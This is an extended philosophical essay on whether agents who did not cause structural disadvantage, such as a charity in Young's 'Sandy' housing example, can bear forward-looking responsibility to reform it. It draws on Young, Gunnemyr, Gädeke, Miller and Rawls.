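# Responsibility for preventing future structural disadvantage without assigning blame

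## What structural disadvantage is, and two ways of being responsible for it

Political philosophers who write about responsibility for structural injustice ask who should change social arrangements that keep some groups worse off when nobody in particular is to blame for those arrangements. One position is that a person or institution can have good reason, and perhaps a duty, to reform such arrangements because the reform will reduce future disadvantage, even if they did nothing to cause the existing disadvantage. Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim state this position very briefly in *AI and Structural Injustice* (2022), a handbook chapter on the governance of artificial intelligence. They build on the work of Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), an American political theorist, whose story about a tenant called Sandy is the usual starting point for discussions of the topic.

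Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a white single mother of two who rents an apartment in a central city and works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. The building is in poor repair and she spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she takes the chance to look for a home nearer her work. Most housing around the mall is single-family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. She needs a car to get to work from there, and the down payment takes all her savings. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords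 there typically do. She cannot pay it, and the family faces homelessness.

Nobody in the story has broken a law or treated Sandy with contempt. Himmelreich and Lim add that the first landlord may have sold because he could not afford to maintain the building properly. Sandy, who has a steady job and looks after her children, is not at fault either. Young also denies that Sandy's trouble is bad luck, like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a prosperous city without large-scale non-profit building. The causes lie in the normal working of planning, lending, building and renting, so Young considers Sandy's situation an injustice rather than a misfortune. Young acknowledges that some people would contest this judgement but assumes it for the rest of the lecture. Himmelreich and Lim also assume it and leave its justification to a theory of justice.

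### Structure, injustice and disadvantage

A social structure consists of the rules, norms, resources and physical arrangements that together widen or narrow what people in different positions can do. The deposit requirement is a rule of the local rental market. Sandy's savings and the developer's capital are resources. The roads and rail lines that past planners laid down are physical arrangements, and they affect which homes are within reach of which jobs.

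Norms work less visibly. Sandy, like many others, thinks the suburbs are more comfortable than the city. Because people act on this belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, which makes the belief truer. Suburban rents then rise beyond what Sandy can afford. Young concludes that structures are processes that people keep going by acting within them, often without intending the result. The owner of an apartment complex and the head of a zoning board also face constraints, but they have far more room to act than a tenant.

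Structural injustice exists when such processes put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities. This is close to Young's (2005) definition in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, which distinguishes structural injustice from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberately repressive policy. The threat alone is enough, so a tenant in Sandy's position who happens to find a generous landlord has still experienced structural injustice.

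The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), separates four elements of the idea:

- a social structure;
- some mechanism that keeps it in place;
- significant harm, or a risk of it, to a group;
- a reason for regarding that harm as an injustice.

The last element matters because the first three can occur without it. When millions of shoppers start to buy online, existing shops lose trade, but if their owners still make a decent living, it is at least doubtful that anyone has treated them unjustly. Wolff also questions whether somebody else must gain, because a structure can do disastrous harm to many people and bring only small benefits to a few.

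A person is structurally disadvantaged when their position in a social structure gives them worse prospects. This is broader than structural injustice, since the shopkeepers are structurally disadvantaged too. Himmelreich and Lim point out that even minor disadvantages add up over time and lead to further ones, so a single cause, such as a hospital algorithm that underestimates the needs of Black patients, can look less serious than it is. They also distinguish what first produced a disadvantage from what maintains it. Poverty and social norms can keep a racial disadvantage going decades after the laws that created it are gone. A reformer has to deal with the maintaining causes, which may have little to do with whoever started the process.

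### Why the liability model leaves nobody responsible

The most common way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, comes from legal reasoning. It starts with a harm and looks for the agent who caused it, either a person or an organisation that counts as one agent, such as a company. Agents are less responsible, or not responsible at all, if they acted under compulsion or were excusably ignorant of the situation. Otherwise blame is appropriate, and punishment or compensation usually follows. Under strict liability, an agent who caused the harm can be liable even without being at fault. For example, if one person's property accidentally damages another's, the owner may have to pay even if they neither intended the damage nor could have controlled it.

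The landlord who sold Sandy's building is the most obvious person to hold liable, since he could have refused to sell or found her another home. But the law and prevailing norms do not expect landlords to do either, and Young observes that expecting it would itself be a structural change, because it would give building owners more influence over who lives where. The affluent professionals who want to move back to the centre might also be held liable, because their demand gives investors a reason to finance conversions. However, no one can show that a particular purchase led this landlord to sell, and even strict liability requires that causal link. A liability judgement also treats the harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable state of affairs, whereas in Sandy's case the normal state of affairs causes the harm.

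Young would keep the liability model. Banks that refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and punishment. But blaming them does not explain the general housing shortage, to which vast numbers of people contribute without breaking any rule. Anyone who thinks Sandy's situation is wrong, and not merely bad, must then explain how there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer, which Estlund (2020) calls the culprit problem.

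One objection to this reading of the case concerns causation. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on Young's posthumous book of 2011, argues that Young's test for causation is too strict, because it counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without it. Suppose that Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. Neither fire made a difference, since the other would have destroyed the house anyway, yet both women are liable. The essay also separates what a person is liable to, such as blame or a share of the cost, from the grounds for that liability. The objection to Young's test seems to be a good one, and if it is right, many ordinary participants in the housing market might owe something after all. But a person or institution that played no part in producing the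 shortage would still not count as a contributor under any of the alternative accounts of causation that the essay offers.

The other objection is that somebody is at fault in Sandy's case. Maeve McKeown, in a chapter of the volume co-edited with Browne, classes housing deprivation as an "avoidable" structural injustice, meaning that its outcomes are foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it but do not. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) extends this category to the way the AI field measures its models. For housing, McKeown relies on Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee. Desmond reports that in American housing courts 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants do not, and that a legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. On McKeown's view, landlords and governments that leave such remedies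 unused bear moral responsibility. The figures make it hard to believe that nothing could have been done for Sandy. But a government is at fault for failing to reform the housing market only if it already had a responsibility to do so, and the liability model does not supply that responsibility.

### Blame, and what a person must now do

Himmelreich and Lim argue that people who find nobody responsible for structural injustice have confused two kinds of responsibility. Attributive responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame for something that has happened, while substantive responsibility concerns what people are required to do. If someone pours water over your laptop in a fit of anger, both apply, because you can rightly blame them and they must pay for the laptop. If someone spills the water by accident and nobody is at fault, you can't rightly blame them, but they may still have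 to pay for the repair.

The example shows that a duty can exist without blame. It is less helpful for someone who had nothing to do with the damage, because Himmelreich and Lim explain the duty to pay by the causal role of the person who spilled the water. A passer-by who never touched the glass owes nothing for the repair. Young mentions an ordinary usage that fits the passer-by's situation better, in which a teacher or a citizen has responsibilities. A teacher has to see that the pupils learn to read, though nobody supposes that the teacher caused their illiteracy. Philosophers often distinguish retrospective from prospective responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats under separate headings. This report calls them backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Paying for the laptop is a backward-looking responsibility, even without fault. The teacher's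 task is a forward-looking one, but it comes with a job that the teacher accepted, and a stranger to Sandy's city has accepted no such job.

The term "substantive responsibility" comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who used it for a narrower question. Stemplowska explains in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* that, in Scanlon's sense, a person is substantively responsible for an outcome when that person has no complaint against others that it arose. Scanlon's example is a woman who hears warnings about the removal of toxic waste, climbs the fence out of curiosity and falls ill. Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* describes the theory as an account of how people's claims on one another should depend on the opportunities they had and the choices they made. In Sandy's case, the question would be whether she had a good enough chance to avoid homelessness.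 The answer would settle whether she has a complaint, but not which third party, if any, has to do something about it. Using Scanlon's term therefore does not give Himmelreich and Lim an argument for the duty they have in mind.

### Two routes to responsibility without blame

Himmelreich and Lim then describe two ways of assigning responsibility for structural injustice without blame. The first is to identify actions that may have helped to produce the injustice, however innocently, and to have the people who performed them put things right, as in the laptop accident but on a larger scale. Young's social connection model also bases responsibility on contribution, in the form of taking part in the processes that produce an injustice, but it focuses more on future change than on repair.

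The second way, which is the subject of this report, is to ask which social changes will prevent future structural disadvantage, or at least make it less likely, even where the people concerned "did not causally contribute" to the existing injustice. It applies to blameless contributors, such as a condominium buyer in Sandy's city, and also to non-contributors, whose actions played no part in producing the injustice, such as a charity that opened there last month.

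Himmelreich and Lim state the second route without defending it. They describe their treatment of responsibility as "very superficial", given the limits of the chapter, and add in a note that responsibility is unequal, with heavier burdens for some because of what they contributed or how much power they have. Their sentence also asks only which changes would help. It does not name anyone who must make them. Written out so that it does, the argument runs as follows:

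1. A social structure will go on disadvantaging a group if nothing changes.
2. A certain reform would reduce that disadvantage.
3. Some agent can carry out the reform, alone or with others, at reasonable cost.
4. So that agent has a responsibility to carry it out, whatever its past.

Suppose the new charity in Sandy's city has the money to guarantee deposits for tenants who cannot pay three months' rent in advance. Landlords will keep asking for such deposits, and families with steady wages but no savings will keep losing apartments. A guarantee would let many of these families move in. According to the argument, the charity therefore has a responsibility to set up the scheme.

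The argument can also apply to agents who contributed to the disadvantage. A city council whose zoning decisions kept apartments away from the mall may satisfy every step, and may also have a duty of repair, but the argument does not rely on the council's history. The first two steps are predictions that evidence about rents and evictions could support or refute. The third combines a fact about what an agent can do with a judgement about how much burden is reasonable.

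The fourth step does not follow from the other three. The charity's ability to prevent some evictions implies that it must prevent them only if we add the premise that agents who can reduce structural disadvantage without undue burden ought to do so. Young does not accept that premise in this general form. She thinks people are responsible for undermining structural injustice because of their own connection to the processes that cause it, not because of a general concern about suffering wherever it occurs.

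## Can someone who did not contribute to an injustice be responsible for ending it?

Young holds that people who did not contribute to an injustice have no responsibility to end it, at least as a matter of justice. This follows from her social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr uses a series of examples to argue that non-contributors can have such a responsibility. The political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke takes a position between the two.

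### The social connection model

Young's other main example is the global clothing industry. In the factories she describes, the vast majority of workers are women, many of them 13 or 14 years old. They typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for far less than the legal minimum wage, and employers threaten or dismiss those who try to organise. Anti-sweatshop activists made demands of the factory owners, but they also asked universities, city governments and shoppers in rich countries to take responsibility. In April 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions.

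Many people found the demand on shoppers absurd because shoppers have no dealings with the factories. The supply chain is long. Young takes an example from Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, who traced how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer. The importer passed the order to a Philippine exporter, which hired a local contractor, which organised smaller factories and people sewing at home. The workers' wages are often less than 6 per cent of the retail price. Factory owners near the bottom of the chain may be barely solvent, and governments that could enforce better conditions compete with other poor countries for investment. As with housing, Young would hold the lawbreakers liable but thinks this leaves most of the problem unsolved.

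Young contrasts the social connection model with the liability model on five points:

- It does not isolate culprits. Convicting a manager who hires thugs to beat workers does not release the multinational that buys from the factory, or its customers.
- It judges background conditions. Practices that pass as normal, such as rapid fashion seasons and large advertising budgets, come under scrutiny along with the crimes.
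- It looks forward more than backward. The injustice is still going on, so the aim is to change the process. If one factory closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else.
- The responsibility is shared. Each participant is personally responsible for the outcome in part, but no one can identify which part.
- Only collective action discharges it. A single shopper who boycotts sweatshop clothing will not change conditions in the factories, so the shopper has to persuade others and put pressure on institutions.

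The workers share this responsibility. They know the conditions best and have the strongest interest in changing them, but they need outside support where employers or governments suppress unions. Young cites research finding that when employers set up monitoring schemes without meaningfully involving workers, the schemes are often ineffective and some harm the workers.

Most of these points could also apply to a non-contributor. A foundation that has never bought a shirt can question normal practices, think about the future and join with others. But Young assigns the responsibility only to people and institutions that contribute to the injustice, so her model cannot by itself supply the missing premise in the argument for the charity in Sandy's city.

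### Why Young requires a connection

Young rejects the view that people owe duties of justice only to members of their own political community, because state boundaries reflect power and accident more than moral right. She also rejects what she calls the cosmopolitan-utilitarian view, that everyone has the same obligations to all human beings and must reduce suffering wherever it occurs, up to the point where they begin to suffer themselves. She finds this view in the work of Peter Singer and Peter Unger.

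Young objects that this asks too much and leaves no room for special obligations to particular people. She accepts that all human beings owe one another basic respect, but holds that obligations of justice need a further basis in some social relationship: "It is not enough to say that the others are human."

She finds this further basis partly in an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill. People who buy shirts rely on strangers to sew and ship them. Because their plans assume that these strangers will act in certain ways, the buyers have in practice made a moral commitment to them. By this argument, a shopper in Chicago owes something to a seamstress in Manila even though they live under different constitutions. Someone whose plans do not depend on the seamstress at all has made no such commitment.

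Young's objections do not seem strong enough to show that non-contributors have no responsibility. Special obligations are compatible with general ones, since a parent can owe more to their own child than to other children and still have a duty to pull a stranger's child out of a pond. The complaint about excessive demands also applies to Young's model. Most people take part in many processes that arguably have unjust results, and she thinks it would be too much to ask them to work on all of these. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, points out that a utilitarian could also recommend collective action against unjust structures, so Young's emphasis on such action is not a reason to prefer her view.

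It is also unclear why a connection should create a duty. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, agree with much of Young's theory but find that it does not explain this. If a family learns that hiring a nanny supports an industry that exploits migrant workers, this raises the question of whether the family owes the workers anything but does not answer it. Aragon and Jaggar also find the idea of connection vague. Almost everyone is somehow connected to unjust global processes, so the model risks returning to the universalism that Young wanted to avoid.

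McKeown (2018), in *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility*, finds three possible meanings of connection in Young's work, which she calls existential, dependent and causal, and criticises all of them. For example, if connection meant dependence on the injustice, it would not explain why the victims share the responsibility. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* raises a similar problem about the word "contribute". Contributing might require only joining a process that would have gone on anyway, or it might require an act that is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together produce the harm. Different people would count as contributors under each test.

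Aragon and Jaggar propose to close the gap with the idea of structural complicity. People are structurally complicit when their actions reinforce unjust structures they take part in, whatever their intentions. The family that hires a nanny because one partner does no housework may be complicit. Unlike mere connection, complicity implies that something is morally wrong, which helps explain why it creates a duty. However, it moves the theory further from covering non-contributors, who are by definition not complicit. Aragon and Jaggar do not claim that complicity accounts for all responsibility for global wrongs, and they allow that people may also have humanitarian responsibilities.

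### Gunnemyr's examples

Gunnemyr divides Young's model into two principles. The first is that all and only those who take part in the process that produces the injustice are responsible. The second is that what they should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Gunnemyr mainly criticizes the first principle, arguing that some people who do not participate are responsible and that some participants are not.

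His most detailed example against the view that only contributors can be responsible comes from McKeown's work on contract slavery in Thailand. Parents in northern Thailand, Laos, Burma and Cambodia sell teenage girls to brothels, sometimes through brokers. The girls sign contracts under which they owe the brothel their purchase price plus interest, and the owner decides when they have paid it off. Higher incomes among working-class men, tolerance of prostitution and the belief that children owe a debt to their parents all help drive the practice.

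Gunnemyr then imagines a group of people who have bought no sex, own no brothels and have done nothing to spread the belief about children's debts. They could obstruct the process without significant burden to themselves by reducing demand, changing some social norms and improving the families' economic situation. Intuitively, he says, their ability to reduce the harm is enough to make them responsible, but on Young's principle they are not.

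Protesters are a more everyday example. Activists against fur farming usually don't wear or buy fur, and those who campaign against the trade in rhino horn presumably don't use the horn. If only participants are responsible for ending an injustice, these people are mistaken about why they ought to protest. The problem is harder to see in the anti-sweatshop movement, because almost everyone buys clothes, so its members are usually participants too.

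The fur example is weaker than the brothel example in one respect, because Young defines structural injustice as a threat to large groups of persons, which excludes farmed mink. A defender of Young could also say that the protesters' actions are admirable but not obligatory. But this reply is hard to accept in the brothel case, where the harm is severe and the group can prevent much of it with little sacrifice. If the group did nothing, most people would probably think it had failed to do what it ought to.

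Gunnemyr adds that the brothel owners, brokers and customers all have financial or other interests in continuing as they are, so if the responsibility falls only on them, an injustice that outsiders could remedy may go on indefinitely. This gives outsiders a reason to act, but it does not prove that they have a duty to, since a wrong could also persist because the only people responsible for ending it refuse to do so.

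### Participants who cannot act

The girls in the brothels also take part in the process, and some are locked up and risk serious injury if they refuse to work. It would be strange to hold the girls responsible for reforming it. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of garment workers who would lose their jobs if they complained and of single parents with several badly paid jobs.

Young would reply that this responsibility is discretionary, like a parent's. Parents must make sure their children learn to swim, but largely decide how and when. Gunnemyr accepts that this helps a worker who has no opportunity now but may have one later, but it does not help people who never get one. Young also says that those who fail in their responsibility deserve criticism, not blame, but it would also be inappropriate to criticise a captive girl for failing to reform the sex trade.

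Gunnemyr therefore suggests two changes. Following McKeown, he excuses participants who have no reasonable opportunity to act. He also treats the responsibility as a pro tanto obligation, which is a weighty moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. The first change excuses the captive girls altogether. Under the second, a garment worker who could safely join a union, but would then earn too little to support her family, still has the obligation, but her duty to her family outweighs it.

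With these changes, people who contributed to an injustice are responsible for ending it only if they can act. It does not follow that people who can act are responsible even if they did not contribute, so Gunnemyr needs a separate argument for that claim.

### Is Young inconsistent about capacity?

Gunnemyr argues that Young's account is inconsistent, or at least in tension with itself. He maintains that everything Young tells people to consider when deciding what to do is a form of capacity. This is fairly obvious for power and collective ability. He includes the workers' interest in reform because, on Young's account, it comes with knowledge about how the process should change. If capacity is the most important factor in deciding what an agent must do, he asks, why would it be completely irrelevant to whether the agent must do anything?

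One answer to this uses his own example of the parent. Being a parent determines who must see that a particular child learns to swim, while the parent's time and money affect what they must do. A parent who cannot swim, for example, might have to pay for lessons. A neighbour who swims well does not acquire the duty by being better able to teach. Similarly, participation could determine who is responsible and capacity could determine what they are responsible for, without contradiction. Privilege is also not clearly a form of capacity, because people who gain from an injustice might in fairness owe more, even if they are no better able to change it.

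But the neighbour does have a duty if the child falls into a river and no one else is near. The parent example shows only that some duties depend on a special relationship, but Young can exclude the group that could obstruct the brothels only if every duty does. The charge of inconsistency is therefore less damaging than Gunnemyr suggests, though the brothel example it builds on still holds.

### If everyone is connected to everything

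McKeown has a different answer to the worry that nobody will be responsible for some injustices that could be remedied. In the modern world, according to a passage that Gunnemyr quotes, "our political responsibility is limitless". The global economy connects everybody to everybody, so there are hardly any outsiders. On this view, the people who could help the girls in the brothels are connected to them, so they are responsible too.

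Gunnemyr turns this reply into a broader version of Young's principle, in which people are responsible for changing an unjust process if they take part in the larger system it belongs to. He notes that this version loses some of the original's appeal. It seems plausible that someone who buys and wears clothes from a sweatshop acquires a responsibility towards the people who made them, but much less plausible that buying bread at the local supermarket creates a responsibility to prevent contract slavery in Thailand.

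Gunnemyr also offers counterexamples to the broad version. In one, a self-sufficient community of scientists has lived cut off from the global economy for many years. They develop an invention or a policy that would greatly improve conditions in the clothing industry and that the workers would judge beneficial, and they could help introduce it without significant burden to themselves or others. In another, a research group accidentally discovers an injustice on a remote island outside the global economy. Gunnemyr thinks both groups would be responsible for helping, though neither shares an economic system with the people who need help. He also asks whether people who could have obstructed the Khmer Rouge without great sacrifice would have been free of responsibility because the regime had sealed off Cambodia.

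The scientists are an artificial case, so it would be reasonable to put little weight on intuitions about them. Gunnemyr thinks the island is less far-fetched, because about a hundred isolated societies still exist. He also attacks the broad principle that only members of the economic system can be responsible, but McKeown is not committed to it. As he acknowledges, she allows that there may be kinds of connection that Young did not think of.

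The broad version has a more basic weakness, which does not depend on isolated communities. The new charity in Sandy's city takes part in the global economy because it pays wages and buys office paper, but it played no part in producing the city's housing shortage. If the charity is still responsible for the shortage, its responsibility does not come from contributing to it. It comes only from belonging to the same worldwide system as Sandy, which is almost the same as basing responsibility on shared humanity.

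McKeown seems to be aware of this danger. In the essay *Responsibility*, McKeown describes the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea of infinite responsibility for every other person as "utterly overwhelming". McKeown presents Young's model as a response to a specific historical situation, and says the model would be unnecessary if people still lived in self-contained communities. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown grounds responsibility in how habits and routine actions keep unjust structures going, and answers the worry about burdens by stressing that people decide for themselves how to meet that responsibility. The Irish Times (2024) quotes McKeown as saying that "there has to be room for people to decide on that for themselves".

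This makes a limitless responsibility easier to live with. But a responsibility that covers every injustice and leaves each person to decide what to do about it gives no particular person a reason to deal with Sandy's deposit. Aragon and Jaggar make a similar complaint about Young. They fear that her broad idea of connection makes it less urgent for any individual to do anything specific.

### Bystanders and the risk of domination

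Gunnemyr's research group invites postcolonial theorists to oversee its work on the island, considers the views of the people who suffer the injustice and avoids violating the islanders' sovereignty. These unusual precautions make it easier to agree that the group should intervene. They also show how much could go wrong, since capable outsiders often have more power than the people they want to help.

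*Who Should Fight Domination?* (Gädeke, 2021) takes up this question for domination, which Gädeke considers a structural injustice because it depends on the positions of power and disempowerment that people occupy. Anyone who fights domination must be careful not to reproduce it in the name of justice. Gädeke argues that three common ways of assigning responsibility (by outcomes, by capacity and by the social connection model) do not fully deal with this risk.

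The charity in Sandy's city illustrates the risk. If its staff decide case by case which tenants deserve a guarantee, families who depended on a landlord's goodwill will now also depend on the charity's, and they may hesitate to complain about the charity or join a tenants' campaign it dislikes. A scheme with published rules and a right of appeal would be better, as would one that tenants help run. The charity has the same capacity under each scheme, so a theory based only on capacity will not distinguish between them unless it also counts the tenants' dependence as a disadvantage.

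Gädeke's alternative starts from a fundamental duty of justice and distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Dominators, the dominated and people on the periphery share political responsibility because they reproduce domination by occupying positions within it. They must acknowledge and undermine those positions instead of simply using them. Bystanders, who are not implicated in this way, have only a limited remedial responsibility to support the struggle against domination.

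Gädeke, unlike Young, gives non-contributors a responsibility of their own, though a smaller one than participants have. Bystanders also have a different task from participants. They support a struggle, which suggests that the people who live under the structure should lead it. In Sandy's city, the charity might fund a tenants' union or pay for lawyers.

Limiting outsiders to supporting existing resistance works well where there is a struggle to support. The limit is harder to apply to the girls in the Thai brothels, some of whom are locked up and cannot organise safely. It would leave outsiders with the least to do where people are most oppressed. The limit seems more defensible as a presumption. Outsiders should follow the lead of the people affected when those people can give one, and should otherwise help them gain a voice.

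In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin argues that people inside a structure can act to transform it, because actions get their social meaning from structures. Marin criticises the view that structures mainly inhibit people, so that only outsiders can transform them. If Marin is right, outsiders are less indispensable than the brothel example suggests, but they may still be able to help.

The difference between the bystander's duty and the participant's may also be smaller in practice than in theory. Hobbs (2025), in *Between Activism and Apathy*, argues that we can expect only so much political participation from ordinary citizens, even those implicated in global injustice, because people have legitimate claims on their free time and reasonably want different kinds of lives, and because society needs a division of labour. Hobbs proposes that they can take on "scaffolding responsibilities"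 instead, which the University of Leeds' *Do global injustices such as climate change, sweatshop labour and global poverty* explains as supporting the activism of others. That is close to what Gädeke asks of bystanders, so a participant and a non-contributor might do the same work for different reasons.

### What could make a non-contributor responsible

If participation does not explain responsibility, it must have other grounds, and Gunnemyr borrows a list of possible ones from philosophers David Miller and Daniel Butt. An agent may be responsible for remedying an injustice because the agent caused it, is morally responsible for it, benefits from it, has communal ties with those who suffer from it, or can improve the situation without unreasonable burden. Participants usually meet at least one of these conditions, which is why participation can look like the real ground. Non-contributors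 did not cause the injustice and are not to blame for it, so their responsibility can rest only on benefit, communal ties or capacity.

Some people who did not contribute to an injustice may be responsible for ending it because they benefit from it. For example, someone who lives abroad and inherits a house in Sandy's city may find that the housing shortage has raised its value, though they did nothing to cause the shortage. Their duty would be limited, since it would be odd to require them to give up more than they gained from the shortage. However, Butt writes about benefiting from an "act of injustice", and Sandy's case may involve no unjust act, so extending the principle to structures needs a further argument. The principle also does not apply to the charity, which gained nothing.

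Communal ties, which for Miller include those of families, groups of colleagues and nations, cover other cases. A long-standing resident of Sandy's city who rents out no property and opposed every zoning restriction may still owe something to Sandy as a fellow citizen. But communal ties would not make a foreign foundation responsible, even if it could help more effectively than any resident. Gunnemyr says we could treat everyone in the clothing industry, from shoppers in Europe to workers in Bangladesh, as one community without stretching the idea too far, but this does seem to stretch it too far. If buying a shirt is enough to put a shopper in the same community as the workers who made it, communal ties are no longer a separate ground of responsibility from participation.

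Capacity is the only basis for responsibility that applies to every non-contributor who could make a difference. Miller's work suggests a reason for relying on it. According to the philosopher Thom Brooks, Miller finds it morally intolerable to let remediable suffering continue, and concludes that we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. When those who caused the suffering are dead, unknown or unwilling to help, the obvious remaining candidates are those who can help. Brooks adds that, on Miller's theory, a nation can be responsible for helping another even if it had no causal or moral responsibility for the other's situation.

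Miller considers more than capacity, though. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's theory, lists six factors that count equally: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit. These grounds can add up, so a developer who helped produce the shortage, profited from it and could afford to build cheap apartments has a heavier responsibility than a charity that only has the means to help.

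There are good reasons not to assign responsibility by capacity alone. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) explains Miller's objection that capacity conflates how effectively an agent can help with how much the agent must sacrifice to help. A small legal charity that knows the local courts might prevent more evictions than a bank could, but only by spending its entire budget. The bank might do less good and hardly notice the expense, so knowing that both are able to help does not settle which of them should.

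Basing responsibility on capacity can also be unfair. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* raises this objection to Young's forward-looking model, and it applies at least as strongly to a duty based on capacity. One country might be unable to afford better conditions for its workers because it wasted money on its military, while another has managed its economy well. If only present capacity counts, the second country must bear more of the cost of helping the first country's workers because it was prudent. Agents who expect this also have less reason to act early.

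Another concern is the total burden, because a duty based on capacity comes close to the cosmopolitan view, which Young criticised as too demanding. The usual safeguard is to require only a reasonable cost, as in the third step of the argument for the charity. But costs that are reasonable in each case can be excessive overall. If a foundation could guarantee deposits in one city for 2 per cent of its annual budget, and fifty cities had the same problem, applying the same argument in each would use up its whole budget and leave nothing for the work it was set up to do.

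The condition therefore has to apply to everything an agent could reasonably be asked to do, taken together. Gunnemyr's pro tanto obligations meet this requirement because other commitments can outweigh them. On this reading, a foundation that guarantees deposits in ten cities has not necessarily failed tenants in the other forty, but it should be able to give a reason for stopping at ten.

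## Is reform owed as justice or as help?

If the charity in Sandy's city has a responsibility to guarantee deposits, the tenants may be entitled to demand the guarantees as a matter of justice, or the charity may have a duty to help them that does not entitle them to demand anything. Philosophers who discuss this question often start from a duty that the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

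Rawls separates obligations, which people take on voluntarily, from natural duties, which everyone has unconditionally. His natural duties include helping people in need and not causing unnecessary suffering. The natural duty of justice requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when this is not too burdensome. According to *Natural duty of justice* (2014), an entry in a lexicon edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, Rawls thinks people would choose this duty in the "original position", an imagined situation in which they pick principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They would choose it because it is the easiest and most direct way to keep just institutions stable.

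The duty to further just arrangements is the most direct ground for expecting reform from people who did not contribute to a disadvantage, because they have this duty whatever they did in the past. It comes close to the premise missing from the argument for the charity. But it covers only injustice, not every structural disadvantage. For example, it gives nobody a reason to restore the sales of shops that lose trade to online sellers unless the loss is also unjust.

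### How far the duty reaches

In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993) answers the common objection that Rawls, by requiring everyone to support just institutions everywhere, cannot easily explain why a New Zealander owes more to New Zealand than to France. Waldron replies that New Zealand's courts and welfare offices exist partly to settle the claims of people who live there, so residents have to accept their decisions. Outsiders only have to refrain from undermining them. In 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, and French officials then obstructed the New Zealand investigation. Waldron thinks the obstruction was wrong in itself, even though the officials had never promised New Zealand anything.

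If a foreign foundation owed only restraint towards institutions that already work, it would have nothing to do in Sandy's city. But Waldron also holds that where the institutions that justice needs are missing, people must do their part to establish them. He uses an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, in which a group in Montana sets up an institute to support philosophers and sends Simmons a bill. Simmons thinks he owes nothing, however fairly the institute spends its money. Waldron suspects that we agree because justice does not require special support for philosophers. Suppose instead that the institute helps homeless people, and that they are entitled to much more than the state gives them. If the institute is effective and no other organisation is dealing with the problem, Waldron says, perhaps we would have to pay the amount it asked for. He admits that this conclusion is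 uncomfortable but wonders whether the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

A deposit guarantee fund that billed the residents of Sandy's city would be very similar. But Waldron also requires an organisation to be legitimate, meaning there is a good reason to recognise it rather than a rival. Sandy's city already has a housing subsidy and a council that could improve it. A charity that appointed itself to do the council's work would have a weak claim on the residents' money, at least until it was clear that the council would not act.

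### What depends on the label

In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini explains the difference between justice and beneficence with two versions of a story. In one, Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for the service and depends on it completely. Carl has a right to the food. He can demand it, and the state can make Jenny deliver it. In the other, Jenny is travelling abroad and meets Carl, who is poor and malnourished. She would be wrong to ignore him, but assuming she is entitled to her money, he can only ask for it, and he should be grateful if she helps. Forcing her to help would be at least pro tanto wrong, even if other reasons could justify it.

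Whether reform is owed as justice or as help matters when a government wants to make people pay who did not contribute to the disadvantage. Suppose the council funds deposit guarantees through a tax on all residents, including people who never bought, let or voted on housing. If the residents owe the reform as justice, the council is collecting something the tenants are entitled to, but if the residents have only a duty of beneficence, it is taking their own money to help someone else.

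Valentini's view does not forbid the tax in the second case. She discusses an example from David Miller, in which five people are drowning and each of five bystanders can rescue them. If some bystanders do nothing, she thinks forcing the others to rescue more than one person each can be justified overall, because lives are at stake. But whoever forces them should apologise, and the people forced should receive compensation, ideally from the bystanders who did nothing.

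Other philosophers doubt that enforcement separates justice from beneficence so neatly. Jacob Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, compares a duty to share out gifts fairly among a group of children with a duty to save one of them from drowning. Sharing the gifts fairly is a matter of justice, yet it may be wrong to force anyone to do it. The rescue is a standard case of beneficence, and it seems right to enforce it. Jessica Flanigan replies that if you force someone into a pond to save a child, you should pay for their dry cleaning, which suggests that you have infringed their rights. Christian Barry and Emily McTernan think that a rescuer who knew about the child and simply refused instead owes something to the others, because the refusal put them to extra trouble. Barrett observes that even Flanigan accepts forcing the rescue overall, so the disagreement is about what the person forced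 is owed afterwards.

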